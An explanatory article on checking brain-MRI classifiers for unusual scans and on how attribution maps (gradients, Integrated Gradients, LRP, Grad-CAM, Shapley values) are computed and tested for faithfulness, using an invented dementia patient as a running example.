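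A reconstruction model is a network trained to compress scans of healthy brains into a short code and rebuild them from it. It should rebuild a tumour badly, so the software subtracts the rebuilt image from the original and looks for large differences. Small lesions are harder to find this way because they change few voxels.

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) tested methods that learn what is normal and mark departures from it. It used scans of people with strokes and compared familiar with unfamiliar scanners on lesions of similar size. All the methods outlined small lesions less accurately than large ones. For large lesions, even the best methods did markedly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Such a method could therefore miss a small infarct in the invented patient, or outline a large one badly because her scanner is old.

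### Comparison with the nearest cases

A neurologist can't easily interpret a distance of 3.3. Baselli, Codari and Sardanelli (2020), in *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology*, proposed that the software should show the radiologist the images, diagnoses and clinical details of the cases closest to the new scan. The developer would supply a library of the annotated cases behind the model, with each case's position in feature space, so that the software could find the nearest ones.

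If the scan is close to many cases with the diagnosis the model gave, a clinician can be more confident in that answer. If the nearby cases have different diagnoses, the scan probably lies near the boundary between classes, and the clinician should be less confident. If there are no nearby cases, the model was not trained sufficiently for a scan like this. Baselli and colleagues expected radiologists to look at the nearby cases mainly when a case is difficult, because doing so takes time.

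The proposal would give the neurologist more to check than a bare number. If the woman's nearest neighbours all had Alzheimer's disease but none had an infarct, the neurologist could see the mismatch. She might also notice that all the neighbours' scans were blurred, which would suggest that the network had matched them on movement.

But the neighbours may all agree with a wrong classification. Training pushes scans with the same label together in the network's last layers, so a scan that the network confidently misclassifies may land in the middle of the wrong group. Baselli and colleagues did not test the neighbour check or settle on a measure of distance. Hospitals would also have to agree to let other hospitals see their patients' scans.

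### Easy inputs and hard ones

Researchers test these checks by mixing suitable scans with abnormal ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the software rates a random abnormal scan as more unusual than a random suitable one, which would be 50% if it were guessing. The number of false alarms depends on the cut-off, so many studies choose one that catches 95% of the abnormal scans and then count how many suitable scans the software flags.

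Lotfi and colleagues started with a network that separates glioblastoma from less aggressive gliomas on T1-weighted MRI. They had 155 suitable test scans. The table gives results for their density model.

| Abnormal input | AUROC | Suitable scans flagged when 95% of abnormal ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| MRI of the abdomen or lower spine | 100% | 0% |
| Simulated motion or noise | 100% | 0% |
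| CT of the head | 99% | 4% |
| T1-weighted MRI with contrast agent | 96% | 15% |
| White-matter lesions | 85% | 54% |
| Brain tumours in children | 81% | 72% |
| Healthy brains | 63% | 84% |
| Reduced resolution | 62% | 90% |
| Glioma patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 60% | 85% |
| Stroke | 59% | 83% |

Software can easily detect a scan of a different organ or the artefacts that Lotfi and colleagues produced by computer, though it may find slight movement by a real patient harder to detect. Unfamiliar diseases are much harder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a stroke. To catch about 48 of them, the software would also flag about 785 of the 950 suitable scans. Roughly one in 17 flagged scans would show a stroke, compared with one in 20 scans picked at random. The result for healthy brains is also worrying, because this classifier can only choose between two grades of tumour, so it would assign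 a grade to a person who has no tumour.

Across all the abnormal inputs combined, the density model did only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 85% compared with 81%. Using the classifier's highest class score as a warning gave an AUROC of 47%, no better than guessing.

Gutbrod and colleagues got much better results with a network that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 96% both on a group of stroke, glioma and CT scans and on a second group of T2-weighted images and scans from a machine they had left out of training. A version that combines distances from several layers of the network reached 99% on the first group and 100% on the second. Heart and abdominal scans were again easy, at 100% for both.

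There are two reasons to doubt that a hospital would see such figures for stroke. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the methods on samples from the same abnormal datasets they tested on, whereas a hospital can't know in advance what unusual scans it will receive. The stroke and tumour scans also came from other research projects, so a check could have detected the different source rather than the disease. Gutbrod and colleagues found signs of this in their tests on microscope slides. Their best method reached 99% when the tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but only 72% when the tumour type alone differed. They concluded that it depended heavily on differences in how the images were made. Lotfi and colleagues trained their network on scans from several centres, which may have made a scan's source less useful for detecting unusual scans and would help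 explain the poor result for stroke.

A check could therefore flag the invented patient because of the old scanner and still miss the infarct. Neither benchmark has a category for patients with two diseases at once, such as Alzheimer's disease and a stroke, although that is one of the most likely explanations for her scan.

Developers can also make a check look good by testing it only on easy inputs. Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, describe a web application that sorts images into three types of tumour or no tumour. The software first compares the red, green and blue values, which are equal in a grey image, and rejects the image if they differ by 20 or more on average. It then rejects anything with a Mahalanobis distance above 80, a highest class score below 0.80, or an entropy above 1.0. Entropy measures how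 evenly the scores spread over the classes. (The entropy rule adds nothing here. With four classes and a highest score of at least 0.80, entropy can't exceed 0.72.)

Gupta and Monga tested the system on 50 brain MRI images and 50 other images, a mixture of photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. It rejected all 50 of the other images and wrongly rejected one MRI image. But the colour check alone also caught all 50, so the test shows little about the more sophisticated part. The reported false alarms are also inconsistent. The colour check alone wrongly rejected three MRI images, and a later check can't restore a rejected image, so the full system should have rejected at least three. Gupta and Monga acknowledge that they left out harder inputs, such as brain CT and MRI with artefacts. Their system is a useful illustration of how the parts fit together, but the test shows only that it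 can reject images that are obviously not brain MRI.

### Unusual scans classified correctly, ordinary scans misclassified

Even a check that recognised every unfamiliar scan would miss some errors, because a classifier can also misjudge familiar scans. It could also flag scans that the classifier judges correctly. Wen and colleagues' whole-brain network was as accurate on the Australian scans as on unseen ADNI patients, yet a check sensitive to scanners might have sent most of the Australian scans to a radiologist for no benefit. The two benchmarks treat scans from new machines differently. Gutbrod and colleagues count them as abnormal inputs that the software should catch. Lotfi and colleagues included 80 scans from a Bern hospital that contributed no training data, and they count any flag on those as a false alarm. Which approach is right depends on whether the classifier stays accurate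 on the new machine, which a distance measure can't determine.

The more dangerous failure is to accept a scan that the model then misclassifies. Wen and colleagues' network misclassified about 15% of unseen ADNI participants, averaging the error rates for sick and healthy people, and many of those scans probably looked ordinary. Early Alzheimer's disease can resemble normal ageing, even to a model trained on many similar cases.

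Three of the thymic tumours in the study by van Daalen and colleagues show how distance can help or mislead. They let the distances overrule the model's answer when the other class was closer:

- The model called one low-risk tumour high-risk. It lay closer to the low-risk cases, so the distances corrected the error.
- The model correctly called another tumour high-risk, with a probability of 70%. It lay only 0.19 from a low-risk case, so the distances replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That distance is just below the low-risk median and would have earned a green light.
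- The model gave a low-risk tumour a 98% probability of being high-risk, and the distances agreed. But the nearest high-risk case was 0.51 away, while three quarters of the distances within the high-risk training group were no more than 0.38. The traffic light would have been red.

Three chosen examples can't show how often each outcome occurs. Researchers have to count how many of a classifier's errors a check catches and how many correct answers it wrongly flags, preferably on scans from ordinary care. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, say that most such checks have been tested only on controlled research datasets. Using scans from 500 patients, they set out to test whether six of these checks could identify the actual failures of a liver-outlining model already in use. A hospital would need a similar test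 of its brain classifier before it could treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

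## How do attribution methods work out which parts of a scan mattered?

Even with a suitable model and an ordinary-looking scan, the clinician still doesn't know whether shrinkage, the old infarct or movement produced the 0.87. Attribution methods give each part of the scan a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Software usually displays these numbers as colours over the scan, in an attribution map, saliency map or heat map. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, this is the most widely used way of explaining a model in radiology.

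Researchers define a part's share of the output in several ways, so two methods can produce different maps of the same output even when both maps are calculated correctly. This is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A model with two measurements

Suppose a classifier calculates its raw score for Alzheimer's disease from two volumes:

score = −1 × hippocampus + 0.5 × ventricles

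The ventricles are fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain around them shrinks. Both volumes are standardised, so 0 is the average among the training participants and each unit is one standard deviation. The patient's hippocampal volume is −2 and her ventricular volume is +1, which gives a score of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

One way to measure importance is to change each volume slightly and see how fast the score changes, a rate called the gradient. Here the gradient is −1 for the hippocampus and +0.5 for the ventricles in every patient, because it depends only on the model's weights.

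To find out how much each of the patient's brain volumes contributed to the classifier's output, the neurologist has to compare it with a reference value, or baseline. The volume's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two.

| | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values | −2 | +1 | |
| Gradient | −1 | +0.5 | |
| Contribution, compared with the average participant (0 and 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
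| Contribution, compared with a healthy woman of her age (−1 and +1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both comparisons use the same model and patient, but the ventricles get credit only in the first. The question has changed from why she scores higher than the average participant to why she scores higher than a healthy woman of 72. Her ventricles are a normal size for her age, so they can't explain that difference.

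A neurologist will usually prefer the comparison with healthy people of the same age, but that comparison hides the effect of age itself. The healthy woman of 72 would score 1.5 purely because of her age, and a developer checking whether the classifier mistakes ageing for disease would need the other reference to see this.

### Gradient and SmoothGrad

In a neural network that works on the image itself, every voxel is an input. The gradient at voxel *i* is

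∂S/∂xᵢ

where S is the raw number for the class and xᵢ is the voxel's brightness. It measures how much S would change if that voxel became very slightly brighter. Software obtains the values for all voxels in one backward pass through the network, a calculation that developers already use in training. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to this simplicity, and it has no settings to choose.

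A network is not linear, so its gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one particular scan, and that can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input. The output rises with the input from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Similarly, a hippocampus might be so small that shrinking it slightly more would not change the score, and a gradient map would then leave it dark.

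The formula that turns raw numbers into a score between 0 and 1 also flattens out. In the two-volume model, if the raw number for "no Alzheimer's disease" is 0, a raw number of 2.5 becomes a score of 0.92, and the gradient for the hippocampus drops from −1 to −0.07. Researchers can avoid this by explaining the raw number, as *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS* does for a model that separates schizophrenia from bipolar disorder. The contributions then add up to a difference in raw numbers, so a contribution of 2 can't be read as percentage points. The final score depends on the gap between the two classes' raw numbers, so a map of only one may highlight a feature that raises both equally and leaves the score unchanged.

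Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at a single pixel can swing widely between two images that look identical to a person. They proposed averaging it over slightly altered copies:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × sum of ∂S/∂xᵢ over n copies of the scan, each with new random noise

SmoothGrad was tested on photographs, and the results were judged by eye. Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range looked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) used 20 copies and 10% noise for brain MRI. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity to small changes and needs no reference. In the two-volume model it would again return −1 and +0.5, because that model's gradient is the same everywhere.

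### Methods that compare the scan with a reference

Multiplying each gradient by the voxel's own value gives Input × Gradient:

contributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the two-volume model, multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives 2 and 0.5, the contributions relative to zero. Zero is therefore the method's implicit reference, and its meaning depends on preprocessing. If the software scales brightness from 0 to 1, zero is black and a black voxel always receives a contribution of zero, which Smilkov and colleagues illustrate with a black ball on a white background. Fluid is nearly black on T1-weighted images, so enlarged ventricles could strongly affect the score but barely appear on the map. If the software instead subtracts the average brightness, zero is a shade of grey and dark voxels can receive large contributions. Multiplying by the image also copies its edges into the map, which can make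 the map look anatomically precise when the gradients are not.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, lets the developer choose the reference image x′:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The software blends the reference into the patient's scan in small steps, with α running from 0 (all reference) to 1 (all scan). It calculates the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the scan and the reference. In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, so the input gets credit for the whole rise. The contributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 steps.

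Brain-imaging studies use different references. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer’s disease* used an image of zeros for structural MRI. *Classification and Visualization of Chemotherapy-Induced Cognitive Impairment in Volumetric Convolutional Neural Networks* also used one, citing Sundararajan and colleagues' advice that the reference should score close to zero for the class in question. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* used the average scan of cognitively normal people, with 50 steps. *Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia* also used the average of its healthy controls, though its data were connections between brain regions rather than images.

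An empty image can be a poor reference for a patient even if it scores close to zero. Siegel and colleagues argue that zero-intensity voxels in MRI are non-brain tissue or faults in the image, so they don't represent a healthy alternative. Neurologists also don't need to know why a scan scores higher than a blank image. An average healthy brain is a more useful comparison, although Siegel and colleagues consider average backgrounds an ad hoc choice too. Averaging also blurs the folds of the cortex, so every individual brain, healthy or diseased, differs from the reference there. For the 72-year-old, the average should at least come from healthy women of about her age, for the reason the two-volume model shows.

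DeepLift also uses a reference, but it takes one large step where Integrated Gradients takes many small ones. For each unit in the network, it replaces the gradient with the slope over the whole distance:

contribution = (x − x′) × (change in output / change in input)

In the one-input example, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, so the slope is 0.5 and the contribution is again 1. The software multiplies such slopes backwards through the layers, which takes little more computation than running the network once on the scan and once on the reference. Siegel and colleagues used the average of 10,000 training scans as the reference. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that, unlike true gradients, slopes over large steps don't combine exactly from layer to layer. Two networks that give the same output for every possible scan can therefore produce different DeepLift maps.

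### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a sum to divide up. It splits the output among the units of the layer before, splits each unit's share among the units before that, and continues until it reaches the voxels. The basic rule for what unit *v* passes back to unit *u* is

share of u = R(v) × z(u,v) / Σ z(u′,v)

where R(v) is the share that *v* received, z(u,v) is the activity of *u* times the weight of its connection to *v*, and the sum covers every unit that feeds into *v*. In the two-volume model, the inputs are 2 and 0.5 and the output is 2.5, so the method hands back 2 and 0.5.

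The rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a share of 1 receives inputs of +10 and −9.9. Their sum is only 0.1, so the basic rule multiplies each input by 10. To prevent this, one alternative rule adds a small number, ε, to the sum (the table uses an exaggerated 0.9). Another divides credit among the positive and negative inputs separately, with a setting, β, that controls how much weight the negative ones get.

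| Rule | Input of +10 | Input of −9.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| With ε = 0.9 | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| With β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| With β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ε rule does not pass back the full share, and setting β = 0 removes the negative input. A paper that reports "LRP" without naming the rules therefore leaves out much of the method. Siegel and colleagues tested four combinations of such rules. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that in networks built from the most common kind of unit, the basic rule gives the same map as Input × Gradient. It therefore has the same hidden reference of zero.

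### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one. Each filter *k* in that layer has produced a small three-dimensional image Aₖ, which is bright where the filter found its pattern. The software first calculates how strongly each filter's image affects the class, by averaging the gradient over all positions *u*:

αₖ = average over u of ∂S/∂Aₖ(u)

It then adds the images together with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

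map(u) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u))

The result marks where the network detected patterns that raise the score for the class. The last step removes any normal-looking region that counted against Alzheimer's disease.

The map has the same resolution as the layer it is computed from. If a scan has 192 voxels in each direction and the network halves its resolution five times, the last layer has six positions in each direction. With one-millimetre voxels, each position covers a cube 32 mm across, which is wider than the hippocampus. The software enlarges this grid to the size of the scan and smooths it, which produces the familiar soft-edged blobs but adds no detail. A developer can get a finer grid by using an earlier layer, but the filters there respond to simpler patterns.

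### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion needs no gradients. The software covers part of the scan, runs the classifier again and records the drop:

importance of a patch = S(scan) − S(scan with the patch covered)

Moving the patch across the whole scan gives a map, and the size of the patch sets the resolution. For a scan of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, moving a 20-voxel-wide cube 10 voxels at a time takes nearly 6,000 runs of the classifier. Moving it one voxel at a time would take more than five million. Some researchers cover whole anatomical regions instead, which takes one run per region.

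The difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the removed part of the scan. A black patch on a T1-weighted scan looks rather like an old infarct, so covering healthy tissue could add a sign of disease instead of just removing information. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a "swap test" that replaces the patch with the same patch from another person's brain. This is possible because preprocessing can align brains so that each region is in roughly the same place.

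Occlusion can also miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose a model's score equals the shrinkage of whichever hippocampus has shrunk more, and both have shrunk by 2 units. Replacing either one with a normal hippocampus leaves the score at 2, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of regions:

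φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [S(T with i) − S(T)]

Here *n* is the number of regions, T is any set of regions that excludes *i*, |T| is its size, and S(T) is the score when the software shows only the regions in T and fills in the rest from a reference. The formula gives the average change in the score when region *i* appears, across every possible order of revealing the regions one at a time. In the example, whichever hippocampus appears first raises the score from 0 to 2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1.

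Ten regions have 1,024 combinations and a hundred have more than 10³⁰, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of them. SHAP is the best-known set of methods for this. Many combinations also produce patchwork images unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these images could distort the result.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they use the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because only that input limits the output. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output is zero if either input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. For a model that needs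 both a small hippocampus and a thin entorhinal cortex, a clinician could reasonably prefer either method's answer.

### What a hospital could run itself

Most of these methods need access to the network's internal numbers, which a company may keep secret, and the hospital would then depend on whatever map the company supplies. Only occlusion and Shapley values work without that access, by submitting altered scans and reading the scores.

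| Method | Internal access? | Comparison | Runs per scan | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | None | 1 | Voxel |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | None | About 20 to 50 | Voxel |
| Input × Gradient | Yes | Zero | 1 | Voxel |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Chosen image | About 20 to 300 | Voxel |
| DeepLift | Yes | Chosen image | About 2 | Voxel |
| LRP | Yes | Depends on the rules | 1 | Voxel |
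| Grad-CAM | Yes | None | 1 | Block of voxels |
| Occlusion | No | Whatever fills the hole | Hundreds to thousands | Patch or region |
| Shapley values | No | Whatever fills the gaps | Often thousands | Usually a region |

"Voxel" in the last column refers to the resolution at which the method calculates. It doesn't guarantee that the method highlights the right voxels.

### One patient's map and a group's map

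All these methods explain one output for one scan, but research papers often print an average over many patients. In the chemotherapy study, for example, Integrated Gradients gave the importance of voxels for each scan rather than for the class, so the researchers normalised the individual maps and combined them. Averages can show what a model relies on in general, but they can be wrong about every person in the group.

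Suppose 20 patients each have an old infarct in a different place, and in each patient the infarct contributes 1 to the score and the hippocampus contributes 0.2. The average map shows the hippocampus at 0.2 and each infarct at only 0.05, because 19 of the 20 patients have nothing there. The infarct mattered five times as much as the hippocampus in every patient, but a reader of the average map would conclude that the model relies mainly on the hippocampus. If the brochure for the hospital's classifier shows a group map with a bright hippocampus, a clinician can learn little from it about what drove the invented patient's score.

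Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained three models to predict people's age from the thickness and area of regions of the cortex, then calculated SHAP values. Averaged across people, the regions with high SHAP values matched those with large weights in a simple linear model, but for individuals they generally did not. This can happen because, as in the two-volume model, the weights are the same for everybody but a person's contributions also depend on how far her measurements are from the reference.

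Even a correct individual map shows which areas influenced the classifier but not why. Colour over the temporal cortex doesn't show whether the network responded to thin tissue, unusual brightness or blur. In the woman's case, either shrinkage or movement could cause the map to highlight the same strip of cortex.

### From numbers to colours

Software usually processes the attribution scores further before a clinician sees them. Siegel and colleagues, for example, dropped the plus and minus signs from their brain maps, smoothed the maps, rescaled them for each person, and hid everything below the 99th percentile. These steps suited their experiment because they knew which region the map should highlight and only its location mattered, but in a clinic each step can remove information the neurologist needs.

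An attribution map without positive and negative signs doesn't distinguish evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it. If the woman's infarct raised her score and a well-preserved hippocampus lowered it, the map would highlight both.

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. With the 4 mm filter that Siegel and colleagues used, an isolated bright voxel keeps about 1% of its value, while the middle of a large bright area hardly changes. This removes speckle, but it would also weaken the signal from a very small lesion. It also spreads colour across borders, so some of the hippocampus's signal ends up in the ventricle beside it. *Generating MRI‐Derived CSF Proxy‐Markers to Predict and Visualize Alzheimer's Disease Progression* used a filter that covers 9 × 9 × 9 voxels.

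A percentile threshold fixes how much of the map is coloured, regardless of what the model did. In a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, showing the top 1% of voxels colours 12 cubic centimetres, about four times the volume of a normal hippocampus. If the model's evidence was spread thinly over the whole brain, the map would still show a few distinct spots, with no sign that most of the evidence lay outside them.

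The colour scale can also mislead. A few extreme values can take up the whole scale and leave the rest of the map nearly black, so Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at about the 99th percentile. Many programs also stretch the scale to fit each patient. In the two-volume model, the woman's contributions of 2 and 0.5 would then give a red hippocampus and faintly coloured ventricles. A patient with contributions of 0.2 and 0.05 would get the same picture, although almost nothing in that scan pointed to Alzheimer's disease. Using one colour scale for all patients, with the numbers printed beside it, would let the neurologist tell the two apart.

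## Can the attribution map be believed?

If the software colours the woman's hippocampus red, the neurologist can count that in favour of Alzheimer's disease only if the network used the hippocampus and what it used there is a sign of the disease. The mapping method can highlight a region the network didn't use, or the network can rely on something in the hippocampus that isn't a sign of the disease. The map may look convincing in either case.

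Researchers call a map faithful if it shows what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, point out that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people don't know what happens inside the network. For example, a faulty method could colour the hippocampus for a network that ignored it, while a faithful map of a bad network might look absurd because it correctly coloured the scalp. A developer who chooses the method with the most sensible-looking maps may therefore choose one that hides the model's faults.

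### Opposite maps from one model

Siegel and colleagues show how much the maps can differ. They trained a network to estimate age from FLAIR scans, an MRI sequence on which fluid is dark and damaged white matter is bright. Such networks often overestimate the age of people with multiple sclerosis, and researchers use attribution maps to find out why. The team compared maps from 142 patients with maps from similar people without the disease.

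Layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values when passing backwards through the network) gave the area around the ventricles more weight in the patients. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient gave it less. The first three methods' maps suggest that the network wrongly treats enlarged ventricles as a sign of ageing, while the other maps suggest that it has learned to discount them.

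Siegel and colleagues argue that the two accounts can't both be true. SmoothGrad can miss features that have already had their full effect, but DeepLift doesn't have that weakness and agreed with SmoothGrad, so the weakness probably doesn't explain the conflict. At least some of the maps are probably misleading, and nobody can tell which ones by looking at them.

### Scans with a known answer

Siegel and colleagues needed networks whose evidence they already knew, so that they could find out which attribution methods to believe. They used about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank, a large British research collection, and changed what the networks had to predict without altering the images.

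Training a network to predict hippocampal volume would not have been enough. Brain measurements rise and fall together, so the network could estimate the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, and a map that marked the ventricles would then be right. The team therefore removed the shared part of each measurement:

corrected volume = measured volume − volume predicted from the rest of the brain

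For the prediction, they took 99 measurements of deep structures or 444 of the cortex, left out any that described the target, and condensed the rest into fewer shared patterns. They did this for ten targets, including volumes, cortical thickness and brightness. They chose by eye how many patterns to remove, so the correction involves some judgement.

They then blanked out the target region and trained new networks on the altered scans. These networks should have learned to use any information about the target that remained elsewhere. R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for, fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus and from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate, another deep structure. It remained sizeable only for the brain stem, at 0.31. The team also blanked out a margin around each region, but gives its width as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another.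 If the margin was 20 mm, the check would place the signal near the hippocampus rather than strictly inside it.

Three further tasks came closer to clinical use:

- Two "artificial diseases" combined a pair of corrected measurements. People had the second disease if their postcentral gyrus, a fold of the cortex, was relatively thick and their hippocampus relatively small. The networks were right 83% and 80% of the time, although calling everyone healthy would have scored about 75%, so they had learned only part of the pattern.
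- Another network predicted the total volume of white-matter lesions, with an R² of 0.93. Separate software had outlined each person's lesions, and these outlines served as the known answer.
- For a network that predicted age, the team compared the 17 highest-ranked regions with 17 that a published meta-analysis links to ageing. This tests only plausibility, because nobody knows which regions the network used.

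Siegel and colleagues scored the maps with three measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the correct region. If the values add up to 200 and 120 lies in the hippocampus, the score is 60%. The true positive rate is the share of people for whom the correct region ranks among the top three. The false positive rate is the share of people whose map has a spot more than 2 cm outside the correct region that is brighter than 99% of the region and its surroundings. The table gives the last two measures for eight targets. The range for relevance propagation covers four common sets of rules.

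| Target | Relevance propagation: false positives | SmoothGrad: false positives | Grad-CAM: region found | SmoothGrad: region found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 26–48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 86–99% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
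| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35% | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |

The first row matters most for a dementia classifier. The network depended on the hippocampus and its surroundings, yet Grad-CAM ranked the hippocampus among the top three regions in only 6% of people. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid raised this to 65% but lowered the figure for the caudate from 84% to 8%, so coarse resolution is only part of the problem. Relevance propagation often marked distant areas that a clinician could easily mistake for signs of widespread disease.

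SmoothGrad also did well on relevance mass accuracy and was the best method at locating each person's white-matter lesions. But it outlined lesions in single patients less sharply than it mapped simple targets, which is a drawback for a neurologist who wants to know about one infarct.

### Why methods that work on photographs fail on brains

Siegel and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned the popular methods to photographs. They ran the same methods on 7,769 pictures of everyday objects with known outlines, and the ranking largely reversed. Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM did well, while SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly.

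Grad-CAM uses late layers, which suit photographs because they represent whole objects built from parts. A white-matter lesion is a patch of unusually bright voxels and has no such parts. The usual rules for relevance propagation favour sharp edges, and some of the sharpest edges in a brain scan surround the ventricles. The reversal fits this explanation but doesn't show which rule causes it.

The team does not reject relevance propagation altogether. Input × Gradient, which is equivalent to its simplest rule, performed well on the brain scans. They conclude that the method needs rules adapted to brain MRI, and that clinicians and researchers should treat its maps as provisional until those rules are developed. Their advice affects a good deal of published work. One review they examined listed 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its relatives in brain imaging and five of relevance propagation. Another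 listed nine and three, respectively, and only one use of SmoothGrad.

Their results also have limits. Most came from one network design, ResNet-50. A second convolutional design, DenseNet-121, gave the same pattern, but the team did not test transformers, a newer type of network. All the scans were structural MRI that had passed quality control, and the T1-weighted ones came from a single scanner model. The invented patient's scan falls outside those conditions because she moved and the scanner was older. The hospital's classifier is also a different network, so a method that worked on the Biobank networks might not work on it.

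### Does the map change when the network does?

A developer can test a mapping method without knowing what the correct map looks like. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity checks for saliency maps*. The first replaces the trained network's internal numbers with random ones and draws the map again. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training cases, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. If the map barely changes in either test, it can't be showing what the trained network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation failed.

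Passing this test is a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM maps change when the network changes, but they can still highlight the wrong place, as they did for the hippocampus.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by asking whether a map can distinguish a network that learned a shortcut from one that did not. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the animal. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did.

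The first network used the shortcut. Its AUROC (here, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat) fell from 92% on similar photographs to 79% when the watermark was equally common in dog and cat photographs. A useful map should therefore mark the watermark much more strongly for this network than for the second one.

Clark and colleagues tested five versions of attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of relevance propagation. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2 to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

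The team also reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. Yet two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation, now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area when it had no watermark.

The images were photographs, and the five methods did not include SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on photographs that had one, so their maps were not entirely wrong to mark it. But the first two networks used the watermark very differently, and their maps hardly showed that difference. An old infarct is also conspicuous and has clear edges, so on a map from one of these methods, colour over the woman's infarct could reflect its appearance more than its effect on her score.

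### Maps of brain tumours

Jin and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on networks that use four MRI sequences at once to distinguish low-grade from high-grade gliomas. The neurosurgeons they consulted wanted a map to show which sequence mattered as well as which part of the image. One neurosurgeon spent 90% of the reading time on contrast-enhanced T1-weighted images.

To know what a network had used, the team created artificial tumours, some round and some irregular. The shape matched the tumour's grade in all of the contrast images and 70% of the FLAIR images. When the two sequences disagreed, the trained network's prediction almost always matched the shape in the contrast images. A faithful map should therefore concentrate on the tumour in the contrast images.

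The table compares five of the methods. The deletion test measures how much faster accuracy falls when software removes the parts a map marks as important than when it removes parts at random. The surgeons rated how well each map matched their clinical judgement.

| Method | Share of the map inside the artificial tumour | Deletion test (−1 to 1) | Surgeons' rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 49% | 0.21 | 0.6 |
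| Input × Gradient | 23% | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22% | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3% | 0.29 | 0.7 |
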